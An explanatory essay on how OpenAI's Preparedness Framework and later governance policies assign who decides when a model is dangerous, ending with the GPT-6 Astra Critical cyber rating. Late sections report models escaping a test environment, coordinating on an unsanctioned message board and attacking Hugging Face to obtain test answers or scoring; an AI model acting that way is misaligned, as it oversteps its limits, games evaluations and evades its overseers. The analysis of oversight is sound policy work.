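# OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and who judges when a model is dangerous

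## The first framework of December 2023 and the chain of decision it set up

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its AI models and deciding what safeguards they require. OpenAI published the first version, marked "beta", on December 18, 2023, and revised it in April 2025. The policy deals with the awkward fact that the company that builds an advanced AI model usually also tests it. Someone has to decide whether the test scores and expert opinions mean that the model is dangerous, and that person generally works for the company that hopes to sell it.

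Developers try to settle part of the matter in advance by writing capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which a model could meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. One example is the ability to guide someone with one undergraduate biology course through making a biological weapon. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine use such thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the underlying approach as an "if-then commitment", in which the developer takes steps it chose beforehand if a model reaches the threshold. It is often unclear whether a model has done so. Several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out a crossing, and they tightened their safeguards as a precaution.

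Deciding that a model is dangerous involves four separate powers. Someone has to set the threshold by writing down which abilities count, someone has to measure the model, someone has to declare the threshold crossed when the results leave room for argument, and someone has to be able to stop a release or further training. One group could hold all four powers, or four groups could hold one each. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. The companies also often measure with private in-house tests, so outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds but still lets the developers write them.

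### Four categories, four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers only catastrophic risk, meaning risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. It sets out four categories of such risk, each with four levels: low, medium, high and critical. (The April 2025 revision dropped the persuasion category and the low and medium levels.) "Low" means that the category does not yet pose a significant problem. The other three levels, in condensed form, are as follows.

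| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Speeds up skilled attackers on key tasks, for example more than twofold | Builds proof-of-concept exploits for well-defended targets unaided, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | Builds working exploits for unknown flaws across all software projects unaided, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
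| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Gives experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or helps anyone with basic training to create a threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, helps anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the engineering or synthesis itself through connected equipment |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
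| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small codebase | Does open-ended machine-learning work that marks a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild with minimal instruction, escapes current security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

A rise in any one category was enough to trigger the policy's requirements. OpenAI candidly called its estimates of the levels "speculative" and expected to revise them. Much depends on a few words in the definitions. For example, the critical level in cybersecurity required exploits across *all* software projects. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but thought this threshold too high, and would have accepted "a majority of" projects or even "a substantial percentage". He also noted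 that some of the upper levels were close together. A model that can help a student who has taken one introductory course make a biological weapon (high) is not far from one that can help anyone do so (critical), so a developer might have little time between the two.

The descriptions also didn't specify which test results corresponded to which level. OpenAI printed a sample scorecard showing the kinds of tests it had in mind. In one, people take part in a hacking contest with and without ChatGPT, and the model is rated "low" if it improves their performance by less than "X%". In another, biologists with doctorates write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some using a search engine and others using a search engine and the model. OpenAI gave no value for any such X and stressed that the scorecard was purely illustrative. That was reasonable for a beta, but whoever turned a score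 into a level would have to use their own judgement and couldn't be held to a published number.

Each model received two scores per category. For the pre-mitigation score, testers ran the model without safeguards and looked for the worst case they knew how to produce, using tailored prompts and versions of the model trained further for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, they repeated the evaluations with safeguards in place. Mitigations could include training the model to refuse certain requests, removing material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. That included testing whenever effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Zvi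 pointed out that Anthropic, a rival developer, had then committed to testing only at every fourfold increase. He also warned that no small team can get a model to do everything that internet users will get it to do after release, so a developer should set its thresholds below the point it fears.

### Two rules and a worked case

Both of the framework's main rules used a model's post-mitigation score, which was its worst score across the four categories with safeguards on. OpenAI could deploy a model only if that score was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if the score was high or below. If a model remained critical, OpenAI could still do work that made it safer.

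Once a model's pre-mitigation score reached high, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its systems against theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards. If the score reached critical, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

OpenAI gave a hypothetical example in which a newly trained model scores high on persuasion before mitigation. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests, includes the score and supporting evidence in a monthly report. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, accepts the evidence. OpenAI then cannot release the model until mitigations bring its score down to medium, and it must guard the model against thieves, who in this case would probably include foreign disinformation groups. The team proposes mitigations, the advisory group agrees, the company's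 leadership approves, and the board does not object. In further tests, the model scores high without its safeguards and medium with them. An outside auditor confirms the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and OpenAI releases the model. The underlying model is still capable of high-level persuasion, so the case for releasing it depends entirely on the safeguards.

How reassuring the lower score is depends on what the safeguards do. In the sample scorecard, mitigations reduce a model's political persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article. If they do so by making the model refuse political requests, Zvi argued, it can still persuade people of everything else. He objected more strongly to counting mitigations under the development rule. He wanted developers to halt whenever further training *might* take a model to critical, because a model that reaches critical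 during training already exists at that level, and nobody knows that the training process itself is safe. OpenAI's rule already did part of this, since a forecast of critical was enough to trigger it and the mitigations had to be ready by the time the model reached that level. But the company could then continue training into critical if it trusted the mitigations.

These limits mostly did not apply to use inside the company. OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so the deployment rule kept a model that scored high after mitigation from customers but not from OpenAI's own staff.

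### From the test team to the board

The Preparedness team, then led by Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed and ran the evaluations. It also kept the scorecard up to date and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the leadership and the board. The team could propose changes to the levels or any other part of the framework. Those proposals went through the same process as a finding about a model, so the same people set the thresholds and made the decisions that followed from them.

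The SAG assessed each case and recommended what to do. Its chair made the final decision within the group and sent the case to OpenAI's leadership with a draft of possible next steps. Leadership appointed the members and the chair in consultation with the board. Membership rotated yearly, though leadership could reappoint people. OpenAI asked the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while not compromising safety" and described a pause as a potentially necessary last resort. It specified that the SAG had no power to "filibuster", and leadership could make decisions without the group.

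"OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designated, made the final decision. The board of directors oversaw these decisions and could demand reports, reverse a decision, or order a different course.

The document's two worked cases differ on who declares that a model has crossed a threshold. In the persuasion case, the SAG chair triggers the safeguards by accepting the evidence, and leadership agrees afterwards. In the other, a new prompting technique leads the team to forecast critical cyber capability within six months, and the restrictions follow once both the SAG and the chief executive agree. The second case fits the general rules better, since they make leadership the default decision-maker "on all decisions". Neither case shows what would happen if the test team said "critical" and the chief executive said "high".

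OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations and mitigations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. The SAG would set how often, and leadership or the board could ask for more audits. OpenAI also promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to models around their release. The SAG would call for safety drills at least yearly, to rehearse fast-moving emergencies and to test how the organisation held up under "the pressures of our business or our culture". Leadership made the final decision on all of these measures unless the board overruled it, so OpenAI controlled the timetable of its own audits. No outside body had a vote under the framework, although Altman had called in May 2023 for an international agency to oversee the most powerful AI systems.

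### Reversal and approval

The board's role drew most of the attention because the directors had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, a month earlier, on November 17, 2023. They stated that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, as O'Brien (2023) reported, but he was back before the end of the month under a new initial board. Press reports on the framework presented the board's power over him as a veto. Business Insider wrote that final authority would lie with the board rather than with Altman, while Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) kept closer to OpenAI's wording.

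A power to reverse a release gives directors less control than a requirement that they approve it. If the directors are divided or have not yet read the file, a model that needs their approval is not released. If they can only reverse the decision, the model is released, and those who object must assemble a majority against a decision the chief executive has already made. OpenAI set no waiting period between leadership's decision and its execution, so a reversal could also come too late. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts on its own servers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it.

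Economists had already drawn a related distinction. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) observed that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the main financial risk tend to separate ratifying and monitoring decisions from initiating and implementing them. Moldoveanu and Martin, in *Agency Theory and the Design of Efficient Governance Mechanisms*, define ratification as giving final approval to a plan or vetoing it; monitoring means observing and measuring what the manager does. OpenAI's directors could monitor and intervene, but they had no ratifying role, because leadership's decisions took effect without their approval.

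In theory, though, a party that can always overrule a decision is the one making it, as Zvi noted. He was glad that directors now had an option short of firing the chief executive. But he worried that the structure had no points at which a single "no" would stop a risky step, and he would have required the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board all to approve a potentially dangerous release. He compared the arrangement to the failed launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but could not block it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) goes further in one respect by proposing that an independent board within the company make the final decision on whether staff may use a new system internally.

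The board's power to reverse decisions also depends on the information it receives. Under the 2023 framework, the board was to receive the monthly reports and the documentation of decisions without having to ask. The previous board's experience suggests why that mattered. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, alleged in a 2024 podcast that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to Fortune (2024). She also alleged that the board had no advance warning of ChatGPT's release. Bret Taylor, the new chair, answered in a statement reproduced by Slashdot that an independent review had found that concerns about product safety or security were not the basis for the dismissal. His answer does not address whether the directors had been getting accurate information, and under the new framework the reports would still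 come from people who answered to the chief executive.

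## The April 2025 revision and its critics

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Leadership still made the final decision, and the board could still reverse it. The revision changed which dangers OpenAI tracks, what a rating means and what evidence reaches the people who decide. OpenAI said it had so far relied on its models being too weak to cause severe harm, and expected this to change soon. It was also releasing models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and wanted tests that could keep up.

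### From a test score to a release

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers AI agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they are a substantial advance. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles doubtful cases.

Staff first run "scalable evaluations", automated tests of tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may be dangerous. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, on its highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks).

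Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In 2023 the company had promised to test versions of its models that had been trained further for the misuse in question. Version 2 mentions such training only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Testing the low-refusal version fills part of the gap, but it shows only what the model can already do, and extra training might teach it more.

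OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the point of such tests is to find an upper bound. Version 2 has no margin for capabilities that better testers might find, and he wanted OpenAI to add one.

The scores go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside specialists. No score decides the matter by itself, because the SAG also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were. An indicative threshold is therefore a warning level rather than a strict limit. OpenAI did not publish the threshold values in the framework.

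If the SAG finds that the model has crossed the High threshold, the model needs a second document before release, the Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. One good argument for each route to harm can be enough. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

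Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, decides whether to release the model, and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. It still appoints the SAG's members and chair, but no longer has to consult the board about them. OpenAI kept the line denying the SAG any power to "filibuster" and added none of the veto points that Zvi had asked for. Stein-Perlman advised readers to expect OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants. Employees have one modest check. They can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, and report suspected violations.

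The last possible step is a review by the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. Version 2 omits the monthly reports that the board was to receive under the beta, so under the framework's text, directors may have to know enough to request a report. OpenAI had separately promised in September 2024 that leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, which partly makes up for the omission.

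Outside experts can take part at three points, always at OpenAI's discretion. They may test a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides that a deployment "warrants" it and suitable testers are available. They may try to break the model's safeguards on similar terms, and the SAG "may opt" to hear an independent opinion on its evidence. The 2023 text said that independent third parties "will" audit the evaluations and mitigations. Stein-Perlman called the new wording weaker but more honest, because in his view OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. But the new wording also makes it harder for critics to hold OpenAI to account, since the company can hardly break a promise that applies only when it chooses. The framework still provides for regular outside audits of the security controls that protect High models from theft.

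### What OpenAI tracks, and what it dropped

OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its operations. Of the two remaining levels, High means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means that it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

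OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of around 2021), and either instantaneous or irremediable. The threshold for severe harm is largely unchanged, except that OpenAI now specifies death or grave injury for "thousands" of people. Three Tracked Categories met the criteria: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

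The thresholds still leave much to judgement. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, and Stein-Perlman pointed out that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. The self-improvement category also has a timing problem. Under one definition, a model is Critical if it produces a generational improvement, like the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (OpenAI gives four weeks as an example) and keeps up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have about three new generations of models before the test was met. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent, but someone would have to judge what counts as superhuman.

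OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capability to a new list of Research Categories, which have no formal thresholds. It reasoned that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, and that would-be builders face physical obstacles such as obtaining fissile material. It also split up the old autonomy category. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, while long-range autonomy and the ability to survive and self-replicate became Research Categories, along with sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards. Because a risk must be measurable to be tracked, a danger that nobody can measure well gets weaker rules, even though poor measurement is also a reason for caution.

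In one respect the new rules cover more than the beta, which largely left out internal use. OpenAI must now have safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, before it uses a model with High cyber capability on a large scale internally. Stein-Perlman welcomed the change but distrusted the evidence OpenAI would accept, which includes good behaviour in tests and even the record of earlier models. A model that did something catastrophic only on rare occasions could pass all of those tests. He also wanted the same safeguards for High self-improvement capability, which requires only security controls.

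Dropping persuasion from the framework drew the most public criticism. OpenAI argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that removing persuasion was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, was concerned about children and people living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous AI safety researcher at another organisation defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Stein-Perlman also agreed with the decision.

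That defence is persuasive for ordinary propaganda, which a company can detect and stop. It is less persuasive for a model at the beta's critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, because the people who would have to notice and undo the harm might be convinced too.

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, feared that companies would drop risks from their policies just as their models came close to posing them. There is some support for this in OpenAI's rating of o1 as medium for persuasion, one level below the point at which the old rules would have restricted it (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*). The rating doesn't establish a motive, and testing did pose practical difficulties. Bogen also objected to the framework's focus on "frontier"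 models. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

### Did OpenAI lift a ban on high-risk models?

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The comparison is misleading because the 2023 limit applied to a model's score after mitigation, while High in version 2 describes what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards.

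Suppose a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, but its safeguards block nearly all such requests. Under the beta framework, OpenAI could have released the model if its score fell to medium with the safeguards on. Under version 2, the model is rated High even with the safeguards on, but OpenAI can release it once they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The main change is in how OpenAI shows that its safeguards work. The beta's method was to rerun the capability tests on the safeguarded model, which OpenAI now considers flawed, and Stein-Perlman agrees. Safeguards usually hold when someone asks a dangerous question directly, but a determined user will try to get round them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's refusals. The Safeguards Report is supposed to cover such attempts, for example by recording how experts fared when they attacked the system. But the old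 rule set a level that the model had to reach, whereas version 2 does not say how much risk is too much. Stein-Perlman observed that "sufficiently minimizing" the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability. That leaves the SAG to judge what is sufficient and the chief executive to accept its judgment.

### When a rival goes first

Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, then judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

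The argument for such a clause is that withholding a capability protects few people if anyone can get it elsewhere. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saw the clause as evidence that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took it to mean that none of the company's safety promises were fixed. Stein-Perlman liked the clause. He did not trust OpenAI to stay ahead of its rivals on safety, but thought a promise to announce a reduction was better than no promise.

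The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards from falling below its rival's, but it also lets the least careful developer set the minimum. OpenAI itself would judge whether all three conditions were met. Goldman and Kahn wrote that the company might even release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already done so. The clause does cover Critical models, but it allows OpenAI only to adjust its safeguards, not to drop them entirely.

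Under a less noticed provision that may matter more, the SAG also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds whenever it assesses a model's safeguards. A careless release by another company could therefore affect what the SAG considers sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing an adjustment.

### A policy without guarantees

Coggins and colleagues examined version 2 using affordance analysis, a method from the study of technology that asks what an object allows or pushes people to do. They sorted the provisions by strength, from those that allow an action, through those that encourage or request it, to those that demand or refuse it. They found that OpenAI requests evaluation of a small minority of the risks in a standard catalogue and demands evaluation of none. Among the governance provisions they coded, the only one in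 the strongest class was the "filibuster" line, which refuses the SAG any power to block leadership. They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation.

This is hard to dispute as an account of who can overrule whom below the board, but other parts of the argument are weaker. The paper treats the framework's duties as mere requests partly because the framework is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file, which is true of every published policy. It interprets the removal of the medium level as encouragement to release medium-capability models, but the 2023 rules already allowed that. It also states that Altman co-led the SSC, relying on the May 2024 announcement that created the committee, but he had left the committee a year before the paper appeared.

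### The committee that can halt a release

The board set up the SSC to make recommendations on safety and security. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee had also gained the power to delay launches. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC holds this power along with the full board.

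The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission written into its charter, still controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, set conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where the risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore stop a model that both the SAG and the chief executive have cleared. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making material changes to this authority, and a San Francisco court hears any disputes under the agreement.

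The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases, along with a requirement that the corporation's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The SSC belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend the board's meetings and receives the information the directors get.

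California's agreement also requires the corporation to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. This provision is potentially stronger because a release could then require the committee's consent, which would give directors the ratifying role they lacked under the beta. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, pointed out in September 2026.

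Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

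Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions it had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter added that nobody had pushed back. His account suggests that the committee reviews models before release and that the company waits for it, which is more than version 2 requires. But the models, dates and reasons are not public, and neither the SSC nor the board is publicly known to have reversed a release that leadership had approved.

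The committee may also lack the means to find problems for itself. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. In September 2026 he and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the corporation. All of the committee's members were part-time directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Such a committee can stop a release, but it relies on the company for the information it needs to decide whether to do so.

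### Who accepts the risk under the 2026 framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new policy sets a much lower bar for harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also brings back the danger that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier, now called "harmful manipulation". OpenAI has not defined any levels for this danger and still prefers to monitor for it after release.

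Under the new policy, OpenAI may not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. It also promises "appropriate safety margins", which partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint, though the policy does not say how large the margins should be. The section on acceptance does not say who makes the decision. For deployment governance, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of version 2 that gives leadership the final say, so the chief executive still accepts the risk. In Europe, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee systemic risk. The SSC reviews material changes to the policy.

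Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. In the Governance Framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside expertise, and it omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI responds that the two policies work together and that its own practices go beyond the law. But OpenAI risks penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks the Governance Framework, and it left its stronger commitments on testing and internal review out of that document.

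## GPT-6 Astra: the first Critical rating

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical capability in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The 2023 definition used "all" instead of "many", which Zvi thought set the bar too high.

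If a model reaches this level, OpenAI's framework says the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard down, but a separate rule requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. No Critical standard existed in April 2025. The appendix to version 2 gives examples of safeguards for High models only, and Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

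### The Hugging Face break-in and an earlier dispute

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a locked-down test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The models were taking a cybersecurity test, and Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that they were trying to get the answers. METR investigated and gave a slightly different account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

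OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought that a plain reading of the definition covered the incident. He conceded that the words "of all severity levels" made this open to dispute, because the flaws the models exploited may not have included the most serious kinds. OpenAI did not answer the question, but promised a technical report and said that the board's SSC was overseeing its review. In September it said that a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical, which implies that the unreleased model in the break-in had not received that rating.

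Johnson's group, the Midas Project, had already accused OpenAI of ignoring its own rules. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI described the rating as a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. Altman, however, called it "our first model that hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards against misalignment that such a model requires, and so violated California's AI safety law. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported, and that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

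The text of version 2 supports the Midas Project's position. It requires safeguards before large-scale internal use without setting any condition, and it mentions long-range autonomy only in the accompanying description of the risk. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the description explains what the requirement is for. But that argument would not help it with the models in the Hugging Face incident, because they reportedly operated on their own for days.

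### Twenty-seven days in August and September

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments. It paused any Astra work that did not yet meet new security controls and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. According to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

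OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 28 OpenAI restarted a large training run it had held back. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that the model had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first restricting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

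Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. There were in fact several pauses, with different causes.

| What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on research computers that could execute code or use internet-connected tools | Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under tighter controls |
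| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Possible Critical rating | As each piece of work met the controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Both developments, and the need for more evidence of alignment | August 28 |

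The two-week pause attracted the most attention, but OpenAI attributes it to a break-in in which it says Astra took no part. Only the pause on non-compliant Astra work clearly followed from the possible rating. On September 1 OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### How good was the evidence for the rating?

OpenAI began with benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and its fix, and must write a working exploit. It gets full credit for a flaw if at least one of five attempts succeeds in running code. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, and in one case it solved a task by recalling a different known flaw. So the company assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only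 after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Neither benchmark is much evidence of what Astra can do against "many hardened real-world critical systems". For that, OpenAI relied on longer tests supervised by its own experts, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 sub-agents. They watched for safety problems but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra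 went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results don't fit easily with the definition of Critical, since both of its parts require hardened targets.

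OpenAI's own experts did use hardened targets, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, because OpenAI withheld the products' names to protect their users. The system card describes no numerical warning levels for the cyber tests, though it does for the biology tests. The rating was a judgement, and probably a cautious one, since OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for High.

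The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later concluded that its own tests supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks, and this one was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it unaided in every run they completed, doing original security research in the process, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute reached its conclusion even though nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result fills much of the gap that Irregular's tests had left, but it doesn't show whether the release was safe, because the institute tested the models with their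 safeguards off.

### How good was the evidence for the safeguards?

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra launching an attack without permission, as the models in the Hugging Face incident had done.

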